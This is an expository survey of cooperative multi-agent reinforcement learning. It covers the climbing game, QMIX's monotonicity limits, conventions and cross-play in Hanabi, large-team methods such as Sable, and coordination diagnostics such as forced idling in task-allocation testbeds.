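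| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |

The best joint action is row 1 with column 1, worth 11. But early in training agent 2 is still exploring, so the rewards agent 1 receives for each row average out close to the row's mean, and row 3 looks best by a wide margin. Agent 2's rewards are similarly close to the column means, which are −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both agents settle on their third action and earn 5.

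They don't stay there. While agent 2 keeps to column 3, row 2 gives a reward of 6 instead of 5, so agent 1 eventually switches. Column 2 then gives 7, and agent 2 follows. In Claus and Boutilier's simulations, the agents stopped improving at this point. If either agent now tries its first action alone, the reward falls from 7 to −30. If agent 2 plays only columns 1 and 2, row 1 is agent 1's best choice only when agent 2 chooses column 1 more than 73% of the time.

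Researchers call this *relative overgeneralisation*. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it as agents being drawn to a worse equilibrium because its actions earn a higher reward on average when the partner's actions are arbitrary.

In Claus and Boutilier's second game, two joint actions are worth 10 and a safe one is worth 2, but agents that aim for different 10-point solutions receive a penalty $k$. Against a partner that acts at random, an action from one of the 10-point solutions earns $(10+k)/3$ on average and the safe action earns 2/3, so the safe action looks better when $k$ is below −8. Over 100 runs per setting, the agents reached a 10-point solution less often as the penalty grew.

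In Claus and Boutilier's experiments, agents that could see their partner's actions did little better than independent learners at avoiding the trap. These joint-action learners keep a separate value for each of the nine combinations of actions, so they can learn that one combination gives a reward of 11. But to choose an action, they average the joint values over what the partner has tended to do, which gives roughly the same estimate an independent learner would have reached. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point about modern methods, noting that in the climbing game a central critic gives the same expected policy gradient as separate critics.

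Optimism does help, which means judging an action by how well it could turn out if the partner matched it. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), an optimistic version of MAPPO earned 275 (25 times 11) in a repeated climbing game, where the other methods earned 150 to 175 (25 times 6 to 7).

Optimistic agents failed in Claus and Boutilier's penalty game because two solutions were equally good and each agent could aim for a different one. In Claus and Boutilier's preliminary tests, agents that also weighed how likely their partner was to choose the matching action found a best solution every time. Optimistic agents also attribute a bad result to their partner's action, which is a mistake when the reward itself is random.

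### A moving target

Q-learning works well when the value it estimates stays fixed. In the climbing game, the value of row 2 to agent 1 is −5.67 while agent 2 acts at random, 6 once agent 2 has moved to column 3, and 7 after it moves to column 2. The value changes because agent 2's behavior changes, even though the payoffs stay the same. Agent 1's old experience therefore becomes outdated, a problem called *non-stationarity*.

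Suppose two robots reach a narrow aisle, and their team earns a point if exactly one of them enters. If both enter, each has evidence that waiting would have been better, so next time both wait. Entering then looks better, and both enter again. If they always adjust at the same moment, they never stop alternating. Random exploration usually breaks the cycle, because eventually one robot changes its action and the other does not.

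Claus and Boutilier argue that both kinds of learner will almost surely settle on an equilibrium if exploration fades suitably, but their argument doesn't establish which one. The fading also makes late corrections slow, since the agents experiment less and each new reward changes their estimates less. A joint-action learner must also revise its beliefs about agent 2, which takes many rounds of column 2 after a thousand rounds of column 3. Claus and Boutilier had some early success with learners that remember only recent rounds.

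### Payoffs that QMIX cannot represent

QMIX requires that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. Each agent therefore has to rank its actions in a single order that holds whatever its partner does. Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, trained QMIX on a game where no such order exists. The table shows the true payoffs, with QMIX's estimates in brackets.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
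|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 12 (−12.0) | −12 (−12.0) | −12 (−12.0) |
| Agent 1: B | −12 (−12.0) | 0 (0.0) | 0 (−0.1) |
| Agent 1: C | −12 (−12.0) | 0 (0.0) | 0 (0.0) |

Agent 1 should rank A above B if agent 2 picks A, and B above A if agent 2 picks B. QMIX can give each agent only one ranking, whatever the other picks, and it put A last for both. The team earned 0 instead of the 12 it would have earned if both had picked A. Once both agents favour B or C, they rarely see that reward, because if each acts at random 10% of the time, they both pick A in only one trial out of 900.

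*MAVEN* (2019) calls such payoffs *nonmonotonic* and points out that a method can represent them badly and still choose the best joint action. The method's estimates can be wrong in almost every cell, as long as the highest estimate is in the cell with the highest payoff.

The failure could come from the ranking condition itself or only from thin exploration. In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) argue that even an idealised QMIX, which weights every joint action equally and minimises the error exactly, can fail because errors on the many bad joint actions outweigh the error on the single best one. Their example is the same table with 8 in place of 12, but for two agents it does not support their argument. A table with 8 in the corner and −6 in the other eight cells also meets QMIX's condition and picks the right joint action, and its squared error is 288, compared with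 400 for the fit in the paper.

However, the argument works with three agents. Suppose the team earns 8 if all three pick A, 0 if none does and −12 otherwise. Now 18 joint actions earn −12, and still only one earns 8. The best fit that ranks A first has a squared error of about 798, while a fit that ranks A last has an error of 379, so QMIX would not select the best joint action even with perfect data.

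Weighted QMIX gives less weight to joint actions that look unpromising, so errors on them affect the fit less. It identifies the promising ones with a second network that estimates joint values without restriction. Rashid and colleagues proved that, in the idealised setting, the method always recovers the best joint action if the weight is small enough.

A method that can in principle recover the best joint action may not reach it in training. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied which joint actions several successors to QMIX settle on. For some payoffs, Weighted QMIX does not stay at the best joint action, whatever the weight. QPLEX can settle on a poor joint action, and ResQ can find the best one and then move away from it.

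Their own method fits the payoffs in several rounds. In a game like the one above, but with 8, 3 and 5 on the diagonal, the first round may settle on 5. The method then subtracts 5 from every payoff and replaces negative results with zero, which leaves a 3 where the 8 was and zeros everywhere else. This table is easy for QMIX, and the second round finds the best joint action.

Hu, Cui and colleagues instead removed QMIX's condition altogether. Without it, an agent's highest-valued action may not be part of the team's best joint action. But they proved that if the agents mostly act on their current estimates, any such mismatch is unstable and training moves away from it. In both of their test games, the unrestricted version learned the payoffs correctly and chose the best joint action. The proof covers only single-state games and solutions that fit every payoff exactly, which a network can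 do for nine payoffs but probably not for millions.

The same limit can arise in ordinary maintenance planning. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), two agents each look after one component and either repair it or do nothing. If the components are redundant, only one has to work, so a repair is wasted when the other agent repairs too. Neither VDN nor QMIX can represent this dependence between the agents' choices.

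### Choosing among equally good solutions

Even with a better value function, the agents in the repair game would face a second difficulty, because either one can do the repair and the payoffs don't indicate which one should.

The problem grows quickly with the team. Suppose that $n$ robots have to fetch $n$ shelves, one each, and every robot picks a shelf at random without knowing what the others pick. There are $n^n$ possible combinations, and in $n!$ of them all the robots pick different shelves. The probability of success is therefore

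$$\frac{n!}{n^n},$$

which is 0.5 for two robots, 0.094 for four and 0.0024 for eight. Eight robots have 40,320 perfect assignments to choose from and would still need over 400 attempts on average to hit one.

Agents that train together avoid this problem because once their choices happen to match, they can keep making them. Claus and Boutilier ran two learners on a game with two actions, where the reward is 10 if both choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The learners coordinated within about 50 rounds. Over 100 trials, they ended up at each solution about half the time, depending on the random seed.

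### Conventions and unfamiliar partners

A solution of this kind is a *convention*. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among several alternatives. The standard example is driving on the left, which works until someone arrives who is used to driving on the right.

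To find out how much trained agents depend on conventions, researchers pair agents from separate training runs, a test called *cross-play*. For two-player teams $A$ and $B$, the cross-play score is the average return of the two mixed pairs:

$$\frac{J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)}{2}$$

Here $J$ is the expected return, and the subscript gives the player's position. The usual test is *self-play*, in which agents play with the partners they trained with.

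Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the difference with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they earn 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine better levers, but which one varies between runs, so agents from separate runs match about one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is the best choice for strangers because it is the only one they can both single out.

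Their training method, *other-play*, leads agents to that lever. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are the ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. Every agent gets its own random relabelling in each training episode, so an agent can't rely on "the third lever" because its partner's third lever is a different one each time.

They also tried it in two-player Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25 and the five card colours are interchangeable. They trained 12 agents with each method, using different seeds and network designs. The base method was SAD, the leading learner for Hanabi at the time. In the auxiliary task shown in the table, each agent predicts whether its own hidden cards are playable.

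| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four self-play scores are almost identical, so a benchmark that uses only self-play would not show the difference. The SAD agents had learned different meanings for the same hints. One used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

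Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three. The self-play agent did badly with people even though it had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their seed. The test was small, but it suggests that cross-play scores can overstate how well an agent will play with people, perhaps because agents that share a design also share habits that people don't have.

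Other-play requires someone to know the symmetries in advance, and it still allows conventions that do not depend on them. For example, one of the Hanabi agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) trains agents to interpret a partner's earlier moves as if they came from a fixed policy, so that the moves carry no secret meaning. In three-player Hanabi, other-play agents scored 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 in teams of three agents that had not trained together. The simplest off-belief agents scored about three and a half points lower in self-play, at 20.52, but fell only to 20.41 in the unfamiliar teams.

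Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found a much simpler remedy. Policy gradient methods such as PPO usually include a small entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices random. Forkel and colleagues proved that with a large enough bonus, an idealised version of training leads to the same policy from every starting point, and that this policy treats interchangeable actions alike. Their example is a game in which matching on action 1 or on action 2 pays 2, mixing those two costs 2, and the third action always pays 1. With a small bonus, separate runs split between the first two actions and average 0 when paired. With a large one, all runs favour the third. (*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses toy games of the same design, with two equal conventions and a safe fallback,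 to test language models.)

Forkel and colleagues report that in Hanabi, ordinary independent PPO with a larger bonus beat all the earlier specialised methods in cross-play between seeds. But in another toy game and in Yokai, a newer test environment, a bonus large enough to make all the seeds agree left them with a very poor policy.

The usual test of coordination with unfamiliar partners pairs agents trained from different seeds of the same program, so the partners differ only mildly. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, wrote 22 variants of other-play for Yokai and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents from the same variant averaged 4.89 together and agents from different variants 4.85, which is no meaningful difference. This result is reassuring about the usual test, but it covers only one environment, and all the agents were trained with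 variants of one method.

### A tabular test of centralised learning

The trap in the climbing game depends on agents averaging over what a partner might do. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) tested how much this averaging matters in a task with many steps. Two predators chased two prey on grids of 5 × 5 and 8 × 8 cells. The agents stored their values in tables rather than neural networks and trained for 200,000 episodes, with ten seeds per condition.

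Each independent learner kept values for its own five actions. Central learners shared one table per team with values for all 25 joint actions, but each agent chose its move by averaging that table over its partner's five actions. Both predators and prey did worse with central learning. Predators took up to 18.2 steps longer to make two captures, and prey survived up to 24.4 fewer steps. The predators also did not coordinate more, by measures such as whether a pair catches more together than its members do with random partners.

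Atif and colleagues then let both predators act on the best joint action in the table. On the small grid, with fast prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On the large grid, predators took 6 to 15% longer to catch the prey in every setting. This is probably because the large grid has about 11.3 million states, compared with 280,000 on the small one, and the agents had the same number of episodes to explore it, though the researchers did not test this directly. In 80 to 94% of state visits on the large grid, the predators had never tried the joint action rated highest in their table. It was rated highest only because untried actions start at zero and most rewards are negative.

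On the large grid, which method finished episodes sooner depended on how the code broke ties between actions with equal values. The usual code for independent learners takes the first tied action in the list, while the central learners' code picks one at random. With this mismatch, independent teams finished sooner in five of six settings, but when both methods broke ties at random, central teams finished sooner in five. The first action in the list was a move to the right, so agents that shared the first-action rule tended to move the same way. This raised a statistical measure of dependence between the predators' moves, even though the predators were not coordinating.

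The result is weaker evidence against centralised learning than it may seem. A single predator can catch prey in this task, so good teamwork was optional. When both sides used the same method, the gap between the methods at equal speed also shrank to at most 1.4 steps once Atif and colleagues removed an extra reward for closing in on the prey. The study is more convincing in showing that learning joint values helps only if the agents also act on them and have tried enough joint actions to fill the table.

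### From two agents to many

Some of these failures provably get worse as the team grows. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the climbing game to $n$ agents with three actions each. The team earns $n$ if everyone picks the first action, nothing if only some do, and $n/2$ if nobody does. When the other agents act at random, an agent's expected reward is $n/3^{n-1}$ for the first action and $(n/2)(2/3)^{n-1}$ for either of the other two. The second value is $2^{n-2}$ times the first, so the actions look equally good with two agents, but with ten, a safe action looks 256 times better than the one that leads to the best result.

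Tao and colleagues saw a similar decline in randomly generated games where the payoff is positive only if all agents choose the same action. With three agents and five actions, 5 of the 125 joint actions had a positive payoff. Weighted QMIX reached moderate returns, and their own method always found the best joint action. With five agents, only 5 of the 3,125 joint actions had a positive payoff, and the earlier methods rarely got returns above zero. Their method still usually found the best joint action, but it also struggled when they raised the number of actions to eight.

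But team size alone does not produce this effect. In Bagnell and Ng's right-or-wrong game, the team loses only one point out of $n$ when one agent makes a mistake, however large the team is, whereas in the $n$-agent climbing game it loses everything if a single agent deviates from the best joint action. Many large tasks are probably closer to the right-or-wrong game. A warehouse with a hundred robots can usually tolerate one robot's mistake, and robots that can see each other get another chance at the next step, unlike agents in a one-move game.

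Tao and colleagues' larger experiments include both kinds of task. In one, eight predators had to capture prey in groups of at least two. All the methods did well when a lone attempt carried no penalty, but as the penalty rose to 5 points, the earlier methods learned not to attempt captures at all. In StarCraft battles, by contrast, one unit's action in a single step has little effect on the outcome, and plain QMIX performed well.

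A toy game can therefore prove that a method has a particular weakness, but not that a given large task will expose it. Showing that requires finding out how much reward the learners lose in the large task when their actions don't match.

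## Experiments that change the number of agents

Researchers who train large teams of agents seldom measure how often their agents' choices clash or how much the clashes hurt performance. They usually report the return and the training program's speed and memory use.

### How large trained teams get

*Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2026) reviews about 120 papers, published from 2015 to 2024, that deal with larger teams or longer tasks. Even in these papers, most of the teams were small.

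| Environment | Agents per team |
|---|---|
| Overcooked | 2–3 |
| Google Research Football | 2–11 |
| Particle environments (MPE) | 2–11 |
| StarCraft battles (SMAC) | 2–27 |
| Traffic signals, SUMO simulator | 2–100 |
| Traffic signals, CityFlow simulator | 16 and 2,510 |

The 2,510 traffic signals come from a single study. Geng and colleagues conclude that the field lacks benchmarks designed for large teams. They also find results hard to compare, because researchers choose different scenarios within the same environment and report different measures.

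The number of agents alone is a poor guide to how hard a task is. According to Geng and colleagues, the difficulty also depends on how much the agents rely on one another, how much they must communicate and how varied their abilities are. Three cooks in a cramped kitchen may have more to coordinate than a hundred traffic lights spread over a city.

### A thousand agents in one network

*Sable* (Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) trained a team of 1,024 agents, one of the largest outside traffic control, using a method designed to save memory. The main competing method was the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), which the paper describes as the previous state of the art. MAT is built on attention, the mechanism behind large language models, which computes a score for every pair of items in a sequence. When the items are agents, 32 agents give 1,024 pairs and 1,024 agents give more than a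 million.

Sable replaces attention with *retention*, which can do its work with a running memory. For each item $s$ in the sequence, such as one agent's observation, the network computes a key $K_s$, a value $V_s$ and a query $Q_s$. It then updates a memory $h$ and reads from it:

$$h_s = \kappa h_{s-1} + K_s^{T} V_s, \qquad \text{output}_s = Q_s h_s$$

The factor κ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of older entries. The memory is a matrix whose size does not depend on how many agents have contributed to it. It also carries information from one time step to the next, which MAT cannot do.

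Processing the agents one by one would make training slow, so Sable splits the sequence into chunks. It compares the items within a chunk all at once and passes only the memory on to the next chunk. With chunks of 32, a sequence of 1,024 agents needs 32 × 1,024 = 32,768 comparisons instead of about a million. The result is mathematically the same as updating the memory one agent at a time.

Sable did best on 34 of 45 tasks in six ordinary environments, and MAT did best on three. With 512 agents, Sable processed up to 6.5 times as many steps per second as MAT. With 1,024 agents, MAT needed more than the graphics processor's 80 gigabytes of memory, while Sable used about as much memory as independent PPO (IPPO). IPPO's return at that size rose early in training and then fell. Where both Sable and MAT could run, Sable's return was slightly higher.

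These are good results for the hardware problem, but they are weaker evidence that a thousand agents can learn to coordinate. This is partly because a single network receives all the observations and chooses each agent's action in turn, taking earlier choices into account. Robots running Sable would need to communicate constantly, so they would not face the central difficulty of a Dec-POMDP, which is acting without knowing what the other agents have seen.

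Mahjoub and colleagues found most standard environments unsuitable for very large teams. In several, each agent's observation grows with the team, and in the warehouse simulator RWARE there is no simple way to keep the task equally difficult as robots are added. Level-Based Foraging worked after some changes but became too slow beyond 128 agents. So they built a new environment, Neom, in which each agent has to match the value that a repeating pattern assigns to its position. An agent observes its own past actions and whether it is currently correct, and the shared reward depends on the distance between the team's pattern and the target.

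An agent in Neom could solve its own part by trying values until one is correct, whatever the others do. The task therefore tests whether agents can learn from a heavily diluted reward, as in Bagnell and Ng's right-or-wrong game, but it hardly requires them to coordinate. With 1,024 agents, Sable's return settled at around 25, which Mahjoub and colleagues take to mean that 40 to 50% of the agents were on target, a result they consider significant given the shared reward. However, that share doesn't rule out a team whose agents all choose the same value. One of the three patterns alternates between 1 and 0, and another has a 0 in every second position, so a team that always chose 0 would get half the positions right in both. In the third pattern, the best single value is right a quarter of the time, so the average over the three would be about 42%.

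In the version published in 2025, Mahjoub and colleagues write that Sable "maintains performance" as the number of agents grows. Plots in the first version show returns of up to about 60 with 32 agents, so the phrase probably means the return holds steady during training, not that it stays equally high in larger teams. InstaDeep's *Oryx* (2025), a successor that learns from recorded data, is likewise described as stable with 50 agents.

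Some of the smaller tasks show a clearer effect. In Connector, each agent has to link two points on a grid without blocking the others. Sable scored 0.85 with three agents and 0.69 with 23, while three other methods scored between 0.75 and 0.83 with three agents and between −0.11 and 0.26 with 23. But the grid also grew from 5 × 5 to 15 × 15 cells, so the effect of adding agents can't be separated from the effect of enlarging the grid.

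### A testbed that counts wasted choices

In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) changed one factor at a time and recorded both the score and *process diagnostics*, which measure how agents interact rather than what the team achieves. Most of their results come from the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed (STAT), which they developed from an earlier simulation of emergency response.

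In STAT, all agents start from the same point, and the tasks are scattered over a grid. A free agent selects a task, travels to it, works on it for a fixed number of steps and then selects another. It can't switch tasks on the way. Agents never collide, and each can see the whole situation, including which tasks are taken, so they only have to coordinate who does which task.

Trouble arises when several agents select the same task in the same step. The nearest one gets it, and the others have to stand idle for that step. Suppose five robots choose at once, and three pick shelf A, one picks B and one picks C. Three diagnostics describe the result:

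- *Assignment conflicts* are the tasks that more than one agent selected. Here there is one, shelf A.
- *Forced idling* is the number of agents that lost out, which is two.
- *Assignment diversity* is the number of different tasks that agents end up with, which is three.

If two robots had picked A, two B and one C, there would have been two conflicts but still two idle robots. The number of conflicts therefore measures how often choices overlap, and forced idling measures the work time lost as a result. The fourth diagnostic, throughput, is the number of tasks completed per step.

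Diversity adds little information beyond throughput and the number of agents. In the published results, diversity per agent is almost exactly throughput divided by the number of agents. This would be expected if diversity were averaged over all time steps, because each task is assigned once and completed once.

Cardei and colleagues trained up to nine methods in each of nine configurations, with five seeds per method. The methods were IQL, IPPO, VDN, QMIX, MAPPO and four others. MAA2C uses a central critic, as MAPPO does, and QTRAN is a form of value decomposition without QMIX's ranking condition. DQN and FDQN are central controllers. DQN learns a separate value for every joint action, and it could run only with three agents because larger teams have too many joint actions. FDQN breaks the joint-action values into smaller parts.

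The table gives the lowest and highest average among the methods. Forced idling is the average number of agents that lose out each time at least one agent has a task to choose.

| Agents | Tasks | Grid | Return | Forced idling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 × 3 | 212–215 | 0.04–0.34 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 × 6 | 196–200 | 0.08–0.41 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 × 6 | 496–513 | 0.13–0.27 |
| 5 | 12 | 10 × 6 | 488–507 | 0.22–0.53 |
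| 5 | 25 | 25 × 15 | 1,246–1,303 | 0.13–0.35 |
| 5 | 25 | 50 × 30 | 846–872 | 0.08–0.33 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 × 30 | 2,649–2,701 | 0.03–0.22 |
| 5 | 100 | 50 × 30 | 5,900–6,144 | 0.02–0.15 |
| 9 | 25 | 50 × 30 | 872–929 | 0.17–0.62 |

### Equal returns, different behaviour

Comparing every pair of methods within each configuration gives 276 comparisons. In 121 of them, the two methods' returns were within 1% of each other. Of those 121 pairs, 38 differed at least twofold in forced idling and 31 differed at least twofold in conflicts. Nine pairs differed at least fivefold in one or the other.

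The gaps were widest with 100 tasks. IQL and MAA2C had similar returns, 6,106 and 6,090, but IQL's agents lost out nine times as often as MAA2C's.

MAPPO and IPPO have identical results in seven of the nine configurations, so the counts include seven pairs that in effect compare a method with itself. The results are presumably identical because a central critic adds nothing when every agent already sees everything. Some large ratios may also be noise. In the smallest configuration, forced idling was 0.093 for DQN and 0.040 for IPPO, a more than twofold difference that was not statistically significant.

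A 1% difference in return can also reflect a much larger difference in how quickly teams complete tasks. A completed task earns 30 points at first and slightly less as time passes, plus a bonus of 10% for every task completed so far. The team loses 1 point per step for each agent that doesn't complete a task in that step. With six tasks, any team that finishes them quickly collects about 243 points before these penalties, and a single wasted step barely changes the total. In the smallest configuration, IQL's return was only 1.6% below MAPPO's, although MAPPO completed tasks 12% faster.

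### More space, more tasks, more agents

Doubling the length and width of the grid slowed the teams down but did not increase conflicts. With five agents and 25 tasks, FDQN's throughput fell from 0.32 to 0.17 tasks per step, and its return fell by about a third. Conflicts per decision fell for all eight methods, probably because agents on longer trips become free at different times and rarely choose in the same step. On the small grids, the change in conflicts was not significant for any method.

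More tasks raised both the return and the total number of conflicts. The return rose largely because there was more to earn, and conflicts rose because there were more decisions to make. Conflicts per decision fell for every method as tasks increased from 25 to 100, since agents with more options are less likely to pick the same one. The rise in total conflicts therefore doesn't mean that coordination got worse.

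Adding agents was the only change that made clashes consistently more frequent. Forced idling per decision rose significantly for every method, both from three agents to five and from five to nine. Some increase is unavoidable without better coordination. If agents chose at random among 25 tasks at the start, an average of 0.4 agents out of five would lose their chosen task to another agent, compared with 1.3 out of nine.

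The effect on the return was less consistent. All methods earned more with nine agents than with five. But from three to five agents, the returns of MAPPO, IPPO, MAA2C and IQL fell significantly, even though the larger teams finished sooner. MAPPO needed about 22 steps for the 12 tasks instead of 29, but the team was now paying for five agents in each of those steps. The lower return therefore doesn't mean that the larger team was slower. (Teams of language models can do worse outright: in *CooperBench* (2026), the success rate of coding agents fell from 68.6% with two agents to 30.0% with four.)

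These clashes occurred even though every agent could see the whole grid, so limited views were not the cause.

### Does it matter if the return is the same?

Someone who only wants the tasks done might not care how the agents divide them if the return is the same, and in parts of STAT that is reasonable. With 100 tasks, IQL's agents lost at most about 15 of their roughly 2,500 combined steps per episode to conflicts, while MAA2C's lost about two. That ninefold difference is only around half a percent of the team's time, so it is appropriate that it has little effect on the return.

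An experiment with an explicit penalty supports the same conclusion. The ordinary reward in STAT has no term for conflicts, which might explain why some methods never learned to avoid them. Cardei and colleagues therefore retrained three methods with five agents and 12 tasks, subtracting 1 point from the reward for each agent that lost out in a conflict. They left the penalty out when they measured the final return.

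| Method | Change in conflict rate | Conflict rate with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FDQN | −22.4% | 0.076 |
| QMIX | −11.7% | 0.124 |
| IQL | −3.8% | 0.233 |

The return changed by less than 0.4% for every method. Cardei and colleagues conclude that diagnostics can detect an improvement that the return does not show. The result also shows that the improvement mattered very little in this task. IQL's agents still clashed three times as often as FDQN's, so the missing penalty was not the main reason for the difference. A larger penalty might have had more effect, but Cardei and colleagues tried only one size.

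In other tasks, nearly equal returns hide differences that an operator would care about. Cardei and colleagues also trained pairs of agents in Level-Based Foraging, where the return depends almost entirely on how much food the team collects, not how long it takes. MAPPO and IQL had returns of 0.984 and 0.994. But 53% of MAPPO's attempts to load food failed because the participating agents' combined level was too low, compared with 19% of IQL's, and IQL collected food 16% faster. A return that penalized time would have revealed the difference in speed, but not the reason for it.

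The diagnostics could also be useful for predicting what happens when the team changes. The published averages allow a rough check, using the configurations with 25 tasks on the largest grid:

| Method | Return, 5 agents | Forced idling, 5 agents | Return, 9 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | 872 | 0.084 | 929 |
| FDQN | 858 | 0.099 | 910 |
| MAPPO and IPPO | 846 | 0.107 | 908 |
| VDN | 867 | 0.148 | 909 |
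| QMIX | 856 | 0.178 | 900 |
| QTRAN | 853 | 0.256 | 889 |
| IQL | 854 | 0.328 | 872 |

With five agents, no method's return was significantly below the best, but with nine, QMIX, QTRAN and IQL fell significantly behind. These three methods had the most forced idling at five agents. Forced idling also predicts the methods' ranking at nine agents better than the five-agent return does.

This result is only suggestive. The nine-agent teams learned from scratch rather than being the old teams with four extra members, and in the step from three agents to five, the return predicted the later order slightly better than forced idling did. But the result fits the idea that a wasteful habit that does little harm in a small team can do much more in a larger one.

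It also complicates the claim that returns become less informative as teams grow. With five agents on this grid, 12 pairs of methods had returns within 1% of each other, and in six of those pairs one method had at least twice as much forced idling per decision as the other. With nine agents, eight pairs had returns that close, and forced idling never differed by more than about 1.5 times within a pair, because clashes now did enough harm to affect the return.

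### Few collisions and few deliveries

The diagnostics can mislead as well. Cardei and colleagues trained MAPPO and IPPO in RWARE and counted how often another robot or an obstacle stopped a robot from moving forward. These are the results for four robots on the larger of two floors, in episodes of 500 steps:

| | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked forward moves | 0.16% | 2.27% |
| Deliveries per episode | 0.12 | 2.71 |
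| Steps per delivery, as logged | 42 | 132 |

MAPPO's robots delivered about one shelf in every eight episodes. They had far fewer blocked moves, but this does not show that they coordinated better, because robots that do little useful work seldom get in each other's way.

The last row is even more misleading, because it makes MAPPO look three times as fast. The logging program records zero steps per delivery when a team delivers nothing, and zero is the best possible value. Cardei and colleagues warn about this and advise reading each diagnostic together with the amount of work done. The same caution applies to QMIX's results in three-agent foraging. When the agents could see everything, QMIX had the lowest rate of failed loading attempts but a return of only 0.03 out of 1.

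On the smaller floor, going from two robots to four raised IPPO's deliveries from 2.7 to 18.5 per episode, while the share of blocked moves rose from 1.4% to 2.9%. But deliveries varied widely between seeds, and by default RWARE also puts more shelves on request when there are more robots, so the extra robots may not account for the whole increase.

### From nine agents to a thousand

Cardei and colleagues studied teams of at most nine agents, while Mahjoub and colleagues trained more than a thousand agents without comparable measurements of the agents' interactions. Results from the small teams are a poor guide to the large ones. STAT has only two comparisons in which only the number of agents changes, too few to show whether forced idling levels off or keeps rising in larger teams. Large teams may even be easier to predict in some respects, since the mean-field approximation becomes more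 accurate as a team grows.

Changing only the number of agents also eventually stops making sense. With 25 tasks and 1,000 agents, at least 975 agents would have nothing to do, however well they coordinated. A useful test would have to add tasks and space along with the agents, but then several things would change at once, as they do in Connector. Trying several ratios of agents to tasks would help separate their effects.

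Counting conflicts is no harder in a large team, since a simulator records every agent's choice. Computing time doesn't seem to be the obstacle either, at least for somewhat larger teams. On the same grid with the same 25 tasks, going from five agents to nine lengthened training by 5 to 36%, depending on the method, and the slowest runs took about 34 hours on a single graphics processor.

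## Measurements of how trained teams behave and where they fail

To count conflicts, a researcher first has to define a conflict, and the definition differs from task to task. Other measurements need less knowledge of the task because they use numbers available from most trained teams, such as action probabilities, value estimates and network weights. They do not explain how a network makes its choices or divide the reward among the agents.

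*Why Global Performance is a Poor Metric for Verifying Convergence* (Abdallah, 2009) gave an early example of a team whose score looked stable while its agents were still changing. In the simulation, 100 agents stood on a 10 × 10 grid, and tasks arrived at the 16 agents in the middle. Each agent could carry out a task or pass it to a neighbour, and the team's score was the average time a task spent in the system. When the agents learned with the GIGA-WoLF algorithm, the score seemed to settle after about 75,000 time steps and still looked steady at 200,000. But the agents' choices were still becoming less random, so Abdallah ran the simulation for 600,000 steps. The score slowly began to worsen after about 250,000.

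### Three measurements of one agent at a time

Khlifi and colleagues adopted Abdallah's measure of randomness and added two others. *Policy entropy* is highest when an agent gives all its actions the same probability:

$$H(\pi_i) = -\sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid o_i)\,\log \pi_i(a \mid o_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is the agent's current observation. A warehouse robot that takes each of its four actions 25% of the time has an entropy of 1.39. If it turns left 97% of the time and takes each of the other three actions 1% of the time, its entropy is 0.17.

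*Agent update divergence* measures how far training has moved the policy from an earlier version $\pi_i'$:

$$D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \pi_i') = \sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid o_i)\,\log \frac{\pi_i(a \mid o_i)}{\pi_i'(a \mid o_i)}$$

If the robot that turned left 97% of the time switches to turning right 97% of the time, its entropy stays at 0.17, but the divergence between its old and new policies is 4.39. A robot that keeps choosing at random has the highest possible entropy and a divergence of zero. Neither entropy nor divergence measures how well a policy performs.

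*Task switching* summarises which actions an agent uses when it is tested. Let $\mathbf{a}_i^t$ be a list of zeros with a single one marking the action that agent $i$ took at step $t$. Then

$$\mathcal{T}_i = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T} \mathbf{a}_i^t\Big)$$

The sum counts how often the agent took each action. The softmax function raises $e$ to the power of each count and divides each result by their total, which greatly exaggerates small differences. If a robot takes its four actions 130, 125, 125 and 120 times in 500 steps, the first action makes up 26% of the robot's choices but has a task-switching value of 98.7%. If Khlifi and colleagues computed the measure as published, a plot in which one action dominates may reflect only a slight preference.

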